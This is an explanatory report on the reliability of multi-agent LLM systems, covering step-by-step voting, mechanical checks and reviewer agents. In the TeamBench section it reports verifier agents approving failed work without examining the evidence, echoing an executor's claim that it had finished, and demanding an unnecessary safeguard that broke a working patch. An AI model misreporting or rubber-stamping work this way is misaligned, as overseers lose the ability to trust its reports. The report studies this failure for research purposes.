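# Are teams of LLM agents reliable only in narrow, deterministic domains?

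## What do "narrow", "deterministic" and "reliable" mean here?

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which the model outputs an action, software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Since about 2023, developers have also put several agents on one task, where the agents divide the work, exchange results or review each other's output. Many people who build and study these teams (also called multi-agent systems) believe that they work reliably when the task is narrow and a program can check the answer, and fail when the work is open-ended.

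Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning behind this belief in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government. They argue that software engineering is an exception, where agents do well because "outputs are programmatically verifiable and errors surface quickly". They contrast it with law, where only a qualified practitioner can assess the work, and long-range planning, where nobody has a correct plan to compare against and early mistakes compound. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same argument in a November 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. He argued that the best predictor of what AI does well is whether it can practise the task, which requires that someone can reset it, run it many times and reward a good attempt.

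Both arguments concern single agents, and both are mainly about training. A developer lets a model attempt a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. A model trained this way could be good at coding even when no tests run during a session. Good results from single agents don't show that teams will do well at the same work, because a team adds handoffs, and information can get lost in each one.

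Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to a claim about teams. It reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Here it is the connection between agents that is narrow, and the task itself could still be open-ended. Industry experience doesn't settle much yet either, because when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that hardly anyone outside coding was deliberately building systems of connected agents.

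### Agents and teams

A tool is a program that an agent can call, such as a search engine, a database or a code runner. The software that carries out these calls can also pause the loop at a checkpoint, a planned point where a person inspects the work. A temporal check is a limit on how long agents run before this inspection.

A system can make several model calls without being a team of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) counts an agent that criticises its own drafts as one agent, because all its decisions happen in a single loop.

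Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to the others and combines what they send back. Kim and colleagues distinguish four layouts:

- **Independent:** the agents work in parallel without exchanging messages, and an aggregator joins their outputs. In Kim and colleagues' version it pastes them together without comparing them or taking a vote, which not every "independent" team elsewhere does.
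- **Centralized:** all messages pass through an orchestrator.
- **Decentralized:** every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but the agents under it can also exchange some messages directly.

A team's score means little without a single-agent baseline, which is the score one agent gets alone on the same task with the same tools and budget.

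### Reliability and average success

Most published scores are average success rates. Reliability here is a stricter standard that requires success on every repeated attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as reproducible success across repeated executions. If an agent gets a task right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. A firm that gives this agent the same job every working morning will more likely than not see a failure by the middle of the second week.

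Researchers call the chance that all of k attempts succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one does pass@k. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimate for pass^k. Run the task n times from the same starting state, count the c successes, and compute

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. Pass@k is a fair measure if something can pick the good attempt out of the pile. Without that, users are stuck with whichever attempt they happened to get.

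The 43% is the worst case for an agent that averages 90% over a set of tasks, as long as its attempts at each task are independent. It applies when every task carries the same 10% risk of failure. If the agent instead always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, show where some real agents fall between these extremes. They gave single agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.50%. It solved 47.53% of the tasks, or roughly 240, on all 20 attempts, and solved the rest a little over a third of the time. If every task had been equally risky, it would have solved about 0.03% of them on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.37%, nine points lower than Claude Opus 5, but solved only 17.60% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

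Some researchers define reliability more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in wording or tools, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its record) and safety (how much harm the failures do). Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of $(2p-1)^2$, where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails gets full marks. Counting only repeated success avoids this problem but leaves out how much damage a failure does, which may matter more in practice. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which is a decent reason to distinguish the two.

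This arithmetic requires someone to decide whether each attempt succeeded. That's easy for a tax calculation, but for a game design, a person with taste has to judge every attempt, and hardly anyone pays for that. The expense of measuring reliability may be part of why open-ended work looks unreliable.

### Five properties in one phrase

"Narrow and deterministic" runs together at least five properties, and an argument that holds for one of them need not hold for the rest.

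A task is **narrow** when the request settles which objects, tools and rules matter. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a task can fall short of this. The agent may have to discover the relevant files and rules as it works, or it may remain responsible after it delivers a result. A customer-service agent with a fixed rulebook has nothing to discover, but its case stays open until the customer confirms. Open-ended work leaves the goal, the end point or the standard of quality partly unstated. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) observed one agent that followed long, detailed instructions dependably but failed on deliberately ambiguous ones. That fits the claim, but the model was tiny by current standards and the paper reports impressions, not scores. A task can also be narrow without being predictable or easy to check. A two-sentence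 apology to a customer whose parcel is late is narrow, but no program can judge it, no list contains all the good versions, two people can't usefully split the work, and the customer may react in any number of ways.

An environment is **deterministic** if the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agents in it can still act differently under identical conditions, because the model samples its output at random. Work in a deterministic environment can also be open-ended, such as writing a novel in a text editor, where each chapter depends on the earlier ones.

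A task has a **closed output space** if its possible answers can be listed in advance. A program can then tell whether two answers are equal, so agents can vote. The question of whether a company should close its oldest factory has only two possible answers, but choosing one means weighing debts, staff and reputation against each other in an unpredictable economy, and no program can grade the choice.

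An **easy mechanical check** is one in which a program accepts or rejects an answer without judgement, and with little effort compared with producing the answer. Test suites and proof checkers do this. There can be many acceptable answers, since countless different programs pass the same tests. Li and colleagues inspect the database at the end of each task and accept any route that leaves the right records without stray changes. A task can have such a check without being narrow or deterministic. If the task is to raise a shop's online sales by a tenth in a week, simple subtraction can check the result, but shoppers are unpredictable, almost any change might help, and the changes interact.

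It also matters whether the agents have access to the check. Li and colleagues hide theirs from the agents, as many benchmark designers do. Researchers can use a hidden check to measure a team's performance, but the agents can't use it to catch mistakes while they're working.

A **decomposable** task splits into parts that agents can do without waiting for each other. The opposite is sequential dependence, where each step needs the result of the one before. Interviewing fifty residents for a village history is decomposable but has none of the other four properties.

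### Six tasks

The six tasks below come from research on agents. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The ratings are rough judgements. For Hanoi and Minecraft, "closed" refers to each move.

| Task | Narrow scope | Deterministic environment | Closed output space | Cheap mechanical check | Decomposable |
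|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crafting an item in Minecraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deciding the VAT on a sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | With a rule engine | Partly |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Analysing a company's finances | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Designing a game | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

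The VAT ratings assume the simplified rules in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026). Under these rules, an agent classifies the goods, finds the country whose tax applies, looks up the rate, checks for exemptions and decides whether the seller or the buyer accounts for the tax. The rate lookup and exemption check can run in parallel, but the last decision depends on all the earlier steps. The ratings would be lower for real tax law, which has special schemes and disputed cases. Santos checks the answers with a rule engine that works out the correct tax itself, so a firm with such an engine for all its sales would have little use for the agents. A proof checker is a more interesting case because it can verify proofs that it could not find itself.

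With vulnerabilities, a program can confirm that an input crashes the software, but deciding whether the flaw is new and matters for security takes judgement, and Anthropic left that decision to another agent. In financial analysis, a program can check the arithmetic but mostly can't check the assessment of a company's risks. For the game, automated tests can check whether the code runs but not whether anyone would enjoy playing.

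Minecraft crafting and financial analysis have nearly opposite properties. A team should do better at crafting if teams work because of determinism and mechanical checks, and better at financial analysis if decomposability matters more. People who say "narrow, deterministic tasks" without separating these properties haven't predicted which of the two a team would do better at.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

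In its strong form, the claim is that narrowness, along with the determinism and checkability people tend to assume come with it, is both necessary and sufficient for a reliable team. Every team would be reliable on narrow, checkable tasks, and none would be on open-ended work. The claim has to be limited to teams of current, capable models, since a bad enough model fails at anything. It is still easy to refute, because one capable team that keeps failing at a narrow, checked task would show that narrowness isn't sufficient, and one that does open-ended work well on every attempt would show that it isn't necessary.

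The weak form of the claim is that narrowness helps, other things being equal. Reid and colleagues claim little more than this in their 2026 framework, writing only that agents struggle most where immediate verification is missing. A single striking success or failure can't refute the weak form. Testing it requires comparisons that keep the model, tools and budget fixed while changing the task, ideally one property at a time, with a single-agent baseline for each comparison. If one agent working alone is just as reliable on the narrow task, then narrowness has helped the model, and using a team has only added cost.

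## How can many fallible steps give an error-free result?

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula, in which an agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ gets N steps right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. To have a 95% chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake, an agent would need an error rate of about one in 20 million steps.

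This calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the answer. Agents on real tasks sometimes do better because they notice and fix mistakes, but they can also do worse because mistakes often become more likely at each step as the chain gets longer. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols. The models counted perfectly up to some length and then suddenly started guessing, often with round numbers such as 500. In *Beyond State Machines* (2026), agents ran telecom network procedures as sequences of tool calls, and every model eventually broke down as the sequences grew.

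One problem is that an early mistake stays in the agent's history and can cause later ones. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measures this effect by scoring tool calls both after a clean history and after the agent's actual history. The gap between the two scores shows how much damage earlier mistakes do. If any mistake is fatal, though, this damage hardly matters because the first mistake has already ruined the result, so the priority is to catch each mistake at the step where it happens.

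### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that does this with a cheap model and a lot of voting. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, where it works as follows:

1. A program gives an agent the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The agent has to reply with one move and the position that results.
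2. If the reply is too long or badly formatted, the program discards it and asks again.
3. The program puts the same question to more agents until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. The winning move and position go into the prompt for the next step, and the rest of the history stays out of it.

MAKER is closer to a workflow than to a team of agents, by the distinction Reid and colleagues draw. A program fixes the order of the steps, and each "agent" is one call to the same model, with no tools and no contact with the others. Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", but they compare MAKER with a single agent that writes out the whole solution in one go. A single agent that started afresh at every move and answered each question several times would do the same thing as MAKER.

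The mathematics of the vote is fairly simple. Suppose that an agent gives the right answer with probability p, and that all the wrong replies agree on one wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every vote gives a run that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The two runs differ in probability only because of the k surplus votes, so the odds that the right answer wins are $(p/(1-p))^k$ to 1. Every step has to go right, which gives

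$$p_{\text{full}} = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the probability of completing the whole task without an error, p is the probability that one reply is right, k is the lead an answer needs to win the vote, and s is the number of steps.

With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives the following:

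| Lead needed (k) | Odds that a vote goes right | Chance of an error-free run | Model calls, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 99 to 1 | practically 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically 0 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 99% | 4.3 million |

With k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million steps. The task has slightly more than a million steps, so a run without any error is possible but unlikely. Raising k to 4 makes errors 99 times rarer.

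This is also why the number of votes grows only with the logarithm of s. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of choosing correctly by 99, so the chain can be 99 times as long. A task of about 100 million steps would need k = 5 for the same 99% chance. A weaker agent needs a much larger lead. If p is 0.9, each extra vote multiplies the odds by only 9, and the million-step task needs a lead of nine. At p = 0.6 it needs a lead of about 45, and at p = 0.5 voting does not improve accuracy.

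The right answer doesn't strictly need a majority. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for ordinary votes with a fixed number of voters, where the right answer only has to be more likely than each wrong one by some margin $\gamma$. For n steps, A possible wrong answers per step and an acceptable risk of failure $\delta$, it is enough to collect

$$\frac{2}{\gamma^{2}} \ln\frac{An}{\delta}$$

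votes per step. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the votes. If the right answer has a 40% chance, the strongest of five wrong answers has 30% and the acceptable risk is 1%, the guarantee takes about 4,000 votes at each of a million steps. Fewer might do in practice, but it would still be a very expensive way to solve a puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues also calculate the effect of having each agent make m moves in a row instead of one. An agent gets all m moves right with probability $p^m$, and two replies count as the same vote only if every move matches. The cost of a usable vote therefore grows exponentially with m, in proportion to $1/p^{m-1}$. For p = 0.99, votes become about 2.7 times as expensive with 100 moves per agent and about 23,000 times as expensive with 1,000. This somewhat overstates the cost of longer blocks, because a program could compare two replies move by move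 and keep the part on which they agree. But the basic point holds, since a vote can fix a mistake only if the program takes the vote before other work builds on the mistake.

### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random single moves. The strategy determines the correct move in every position, so they could score each move without playing the whole game. Error rates stayed roughly constant as they added discs. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move but was projected to cost much more for the whole task. They set k = 3 and aimed for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, that combination requires an error rate below about 0.36% per move.

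The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. Meyerson and colleagues had started from earlier tests of single models on the same puzzle, in which the models did well with up to five or six discs (31 or 63 moves) before their success rate dropped to zero.

This is one full run, so it can't establish reliability. The case that a second run would also succeed rests on the formula and on how closely the votes followed it.

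Repeated mistakes on the same moves caused the votes to depart from the formula. If every move had been equally risky, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they accepted replies of up to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and had a program repair bad formatting. Discarding long and malformed replies removed much of this excess. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, against about one in a thousand for shorter replies. Long replies were so rare that dropping them barely changed the average error rate, but they tended to come up on the same moves. In one long reply, the agent misread which disc was on top of a pile, found three legal moves where there should have been only one, and repeated its reasoning until it reached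 the token limit.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The correct move was to put disc 2 on top of disc 13. In many replies, the model read one pile upside down and moved disc 13, which was illegal. These replies differed on where in the pile disc 13 ended up, so the program counted them as two different wrong answers. This split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

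### What the result depends on

The prompt gave the agents a method for solving the puzzle, which was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise on every other turn and, in between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method to test whether models can execute a plan, separately from whether they can come up with one. They also decided in advance that each step would be one move. Hanoi is unusually well suited to this because all an agent needs to know about the game so far is the current position and the last move.

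The voting also requires a program that can tell whether two answers match. A program can compare disc positions this way, but two correct pieces of code are rarely identical. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five attempts raised the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by only 2 percentage points.

More votes help only if the right answer is the most likely one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, as the number of independent votes grows, the vote settles on the most likely answer to each question, whether or not it is right. *DIANOIA* found that voting lowered a model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, from 70.0% to 56.7%. The contest has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of four, but such a loss would be expected on problems where a wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

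Finally, the errors have to be nearly independent. Strictly speaking, replies to the same prompt always are, because the model samples each one afresh. The errors look correlated because some steps are far riskier than others, while the formula uses one value of p for all of them. A single bad step can make the whole run fail. Suppose that on one move out of a million, the right answer has a 40% chance and a wrong one has 60%. With k = 3, the right answer wins that vote 23% of the time, so the whole run can't succeed more often than that. Raising k to 10 cuts the chance to below 2%. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) develops a broader theory of when networks of agents and checkers resolve a task, but it leaves this case out too, because its agents can fail to answer but can't be confidently wrong.

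Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and have to swap places, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. They put the optimal strategy in the prompt, used one prompt per move, and applied MAKER's voting rule with k = 3 but without discarding suspicious replies. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12, and none with 13, even though 13 a side takes only 195 moves. The model was almost always right on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. On Hanoi with up to 12 discs, its error rate was at most 8% on every move.

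This is evidence against the idea that a narrow domain is enough. Checkers Jumping is as narrow, deterministic and easy to check as Hanoi, and the longest version tested here is thousands of times shorter than the 20-disc game. But the mistakes look fixable. On its hardest moves, o4-mini usually lost one piece from a long row of identical pieces when it copied out the board. A program that counted the pieces would detect the error. MAKER's format check for Hanoi similarly rejects any reply in which the 20 discs don't each appear exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé left out this part of MAKER, so their result is stronger evidence against voting alone than against the full method.

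Their remedy, LEAD, looks ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the system votes on what these predictions imply for the disputed move. With 13 pieces a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. Pushkin and Abbé also found that GPT-5.2, without any voting, did better on the harder boards when it could make several moves per prompt than when it made one, so the smallest possible step isn't always the safest. The hard moves mostly differed between models, which suggests that mixing models in the vote could help, although different models can still share mistakes.

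### An essay, a product design and a research plan

Open-ended work lacks most of what made the Hanoi run possible:

| Condition | Essay | Product design | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and steps known in advance | No, the argument changes during the writing | Partly, but failed prototypes send the work back | Partly, but later studies depend on earlier results |
| Answers match exactly | No | Only for calculations, such as the load on a hinge | Only for calculations, such as sample size |
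| Right answer is the likeliest | There is no single right answer | Depends on what buyers turn out to want | Nobody knows until the studies are done |
| Errors nearly independent | Doubtful, since copies of a model share habits | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The matching problem might be the easiest to get around. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For an essay, the model could group drafts by thesis, and the agents could then vote on the thesis. But the vote would favour whichever thesis the model produces most often, which is probably the most obvious one. Suppressing unusual answers helps when most of them are mistakes, but a research team that chose its hypotheses this way would tend to pick ideas that everyone else has already had.

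An essay also has no simple state, like the positions of the discs, that is enough to determine the next step. Whether a paragraph works depends on what the reader expects from the earlier paragraphs, what the later ones will build on, and whether the reader is still interested. An agent that sees only the last sentence and a summary can write a grammatical next sentence, but grammatical sentences aren't enough to make a good book.

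### Why not write a program?

A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly with very little computation, which is an obvious objection to the experiment. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can do this, but say they chose the puzzle to test whether systems built from language models can carry out very long chains of steps. They also answer the objection that real tasks usually tolerate a few errors. They argue that some safety-critical systems don't, and that aiming for zero errors forces researchers to deal with rare kinds of failure they could otherwise ignore.

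The first reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it leaves a practical worry. The method needs a known strategy, a compact description of the current state and answers that match exactly. When a task has all of these, a person or a language model can often write a program for it. *Beyond State Machines* found that agents executed network procedures faster and more correctly when a tool contained the procedure than when they had to reason through every step.

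MAKER would be most useful where the procedure is fixed but each step requires understanding ordinary language. Bringing an old statute up to date could be such a task. Parliament may have amended it hundreds of times, and each amendment has to be applied to the text as the previous one left it. Most amendments have one correct result, but their wording varies so much that a conventional program would struggle. Tasks like this probably exist in law, accounting and records management, though it's unclear how many are long enough to need step-by-step voting.

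### Attempts on less artificial tasks

Meyerson and colleagues first went beyond Hanoi with the multiplication of large numbers, where the agents also had to work out how to break the problem down. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. This relaxes one condition, since nobody supplied the steps, but the problems still have exact answers and a calculator is a better tool for them.

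*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes the same combination of small steps and voting for business tasks. It assumes that errors are independent when calls use different random seeds, that each small action has an error rate below one half, and that wrong answers vary. If an action's error rate is one half or higher, it recommends splitting the action further or using a more capable model. However, these actions are difficult to identify. On the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, o4-mini kept making the same mistake across different random samples, and when most agents agree on a wrong answer, voting doesn't reveal the error.

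Other experiments on office work have tried small steps without the voting. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, compared two ways of giving an agent a written business procedure, such as one for classifying dangerous goods or triaging complaints. The agent either had the whole procedure from the start or received one instruction at a time from a server, which waited for the agent to report before releasing the next. They ran 15,475 trials with four models and counted a correct answer as "grounded" only if the agent had called at least half of the tools the procedure required.

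The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 percentage points in grounded accuracy when it got one step at a time, while the three more capable models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy. This makes sense if a weak model loses its place in a long procedure, while a strong model can keep track of it and use later steps to correct earlier ones. All the agents followed the procedure more faithfully when they got one step at a time. In a procedure for vetting business customers, each model reached between 31% and 49% of its correct answers without doing the required checks when it had all the instructions at once, but only between 0% and 8% when it got one step at a time. A bank that has to show a regulator what it checked might well accept losing a few points of accuracy for that improvement.

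In the VAT experiment, Santos varied how many agents shared the five decisions behind each tax ruling. On 40 invented cases, each run five times, a single agent under an orchestrator got 72.0% right, and five agents with one decision each got 77.0%. Two intermediate arrangements each got 83.0%. Agents with wide responsibilities tended to go wrong first on which country's tax applied, while those with the narrowest tended to go wrong first on the final decision. The intermediate arrangements' advantage over the five-agent split didn't reach the threshold Santos had set beforehand, so it may be noise. But the results give no sign that splitting a task as finely as possible is best without voting on each piece.

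Santos also inserted a single invented but correctly formatted record into the process. It lowered accuracy in every arrangement, most of all in those that divided the work most finely. Format checks like MAKER's can't stop such a record. If several agents had voted on each decision, the others would probably have outvoted one false record, unless they had made up the same thing.

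## What does a mechanical check add to agents reviewing each other?

Voting works when the right answer is the most common one and a program can tell which answers match. A mechanical check requires neither condition, because the right answer only has to appear once.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. If a perfect check examines every attempt, the team therefore succeeds with probability

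$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

An agent that is right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* applies this calculation to what the psychologist Ivan Steiner called disjunctive tasks, where a group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the group recognises it.

A vote on the same 50 attempts would almost certainly fail if each attempt had a 20% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. On average, the right answer would get two or three votes and that wrong answer ten.

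A team of agents can produce a correct answer without recognising it as correct. *Multi-agent Scaling* tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one agent got 34.3% right, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4%. But going from 2 voters to 30 raised the vote's score by only 0.3 percentage points. The prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably made the copies more alike. Two models reasoned first anyway, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points on average from having 30 voters, so voting can recover some of the correct answers that would otherwise be missed.

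The same thing happened on rough numerical estimates, where answers can't match exactly and the team averaged them. At least one of 30 agents came within a factor of ten of the reference figure on 57.3% of questions. The average did so on 33.4%, barely better than a single agent's 31.6%.

### What a faulty check costs

Most checks let some wrong answers through. If right answers always pass and wrong ones pass at rate f, the share of accepted answers that are right is

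$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

In 1,000 attempts, the agent that is right 5% of the time produces 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones. A check with f = 10% accepts the 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 34% of the answers it accepts are right. At f = 49%, this falls to about 10%.

If a team submits the first answer its check accepts, making more attempts gets it an accepted answer sooner but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. Accepted answers are more reliable on easier tasks, even with the same check. If the agent is right 80% of the time and f = 10%, about 98% of accepted answers are right. A developer who tests a reviewer on easy tasks could therefore badly overestimate how much it will help on hard ones.

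### Verifier agents in TeamBench

The 49% is a measured figure. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, built a benchmark from 851 task templates, mostly bug reports from open-source software. Each team has three agents:

- The planner reads the full requirements but can't change any files.
- The executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief.
- The verifier reads the requirements, the finished files and the executor's test logs, then approves or rejects the work.

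The operating system enforces these limits. Afterwards, a script that the agents can't see tests the work. The verifier can't run anything itself, so it can only review the work by reading it.

Kim and colleagues tried every assignment of three small models to the three roles. The verifiers approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the script, or 49.4%. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's statement that it had finished. Nearly half of all runs ended without a verdict, often because of timeouts or software errors. Counting these runs as rejections lowers the rate to 22.3%, but the verifiers did not actually reject the work in them.

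The verifiers rarely made the opposite mistake, rejecting only 6.6% of the submissions that passed the script. Their rejections were therefore reliable, and about 95% of rejected submissions had failed. Approvals were much less reliable, since 43% of approved submissions passed, compared with 28% of all submissions with a verdict. For Gemini-3 Flash, the figures were 45% and 43%, so its approval said almost nothing about whether a submission would pass.

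A bad reviewer can also damage good work by asking for changes. In one bug fix for Django, a web framework, the verifier responded to a patch that would have raised the score by asking for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor's rewrite broke an existing test. When Gemini-3 Flash filled every role, removing the verifier raised the average pass rate on the script's checks by 5.5 percentage points across 155 tasks.

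That result probably doesn't generalise, since Gemini-3 Flash was the worst of the three verifiers. On a separate set of 90 tasks, removing the verifier raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 27.8% to 34.4% but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 37.8% to 33.3%.

On the 155 tasks, the full team beat a single agent by only 0.5 points on average, which could easily be chance. The team did 15.7 points better on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and between 6.8 and 10.1 points worse on the three-fifths where the single agent scored highest. Kim and colleagues conclude that planning helps an agent that is stuck, while a verifier's interventions spoil nearly finished work. This is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if teams made no difference, because the single agent's score is used both to sort the tasks and to measure the team's gain. The team will therefore look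 good on tasks where the single agent was unlucky.

The comparison between models has a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of the 90 tasks alone and 27.8% in a team, but the low solo score may reflect a quirk of the set-up. The model also passed 27.8% alone when it couldn't read the full requirements, and it's hard to see why less information would help.

A smaller TeamBench experiment gave the planner a mechanical tool, such as a security scanner or a type checker. Over five tasks, teams averaged 60.6% with the tool's analysis and 44.9% without it, while a single agent averaged 36.7%. The analysis helped on all five tasks, though that is too few to settle much.

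### Correlated errors and extra reviewers

An obvious remedy for a weak reviewer is to add a second and require both to approve. If each passes 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong answers get past both. For the agent that is right 5% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 34% to 84%.

Agents that review each other tend to miss the same mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and common misconceptions. They assume that each reviewer has an underlying score for each item and approves the item when the score crosses a threshold. The scores for repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so a majority vote of three samples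 was hardly better than a single sample. For open models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6.

Their model gives the following results for two reviewers who must both approve, again assuming that right answers always pass and that 5% of attempts are right:

| Reviewers | Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 34% |
| Two copies of one model (correlation near 1) | About 10% | About 34% |
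| Two models from different families (correlation 0.6) | About 4% | About 57% |
| Two with independent errors | 1% | 84% |

Using a different model for the second review is worthwhile, but it brings less than half of the improvement that independent reviews would. By Li and Hai's formula, even an infinitely large panel deciding by majority would be wrong about 14% of the time if each member was right 80% of the time and their scores had a correlation of 0.6.

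*Multi-agent Scaling* expresses the same problem as an effective number of agents. If r is the correlation between agents' errors, N agents reduce random variation in a vote or average only as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent agents would. With r = 0 this is N, and with r = 1 it is 1. However many agents join, it never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand agents are worth less than two. The 13 models had values of r between 0.64 and 0.93, which made 30 copies worth between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. (This r compares right and wrong answers directly, so Li and Hai's 0.6 doesn't belong in the formula.)

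As with the hardest moves in the Towers of Hanoi, r is high because some questions are far harder for a model than others, not because the copies influence each other.

A team with a good mechanical check can use a right answer that only one member finds, so the effective number doesn't limit what the team can do. The GSM8K results show that a team of 30 can be worth little more than one agent in a vote and still have a much better chance that at least one member is right. Correlated errors reduce that chance, and no check can help if every agent is certain to fail.

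Mixing models reduces r, but the weaker models can then outvote the strongest. In *Multi-agent Scaling*, where every member had an equal vote, the best mixed team of five had r = 0.37 and scored 83.2%, while its strongest member scored 86.8% alone. With a mechanical check, nobody has to know in advance which member to trust.

### Complete, partial and missing checks

*DIANOIA* puts finding and recognising into one equation. A team's success rate is its coverage, the probability that at least one proposal is right, multiplied by how efficiently the team turns coverage into right final answers. The efficiency depends largely on which of three kinds of check is available:

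- **Complete check:** the result settles whether the answer is right, as when a program runs code against the tests that define success.
- **Partial check:** a language model examines the answer and gives a useful but fallible verdict.
- **No external check:** the agents have only their own opinions, as in much open-ended work.

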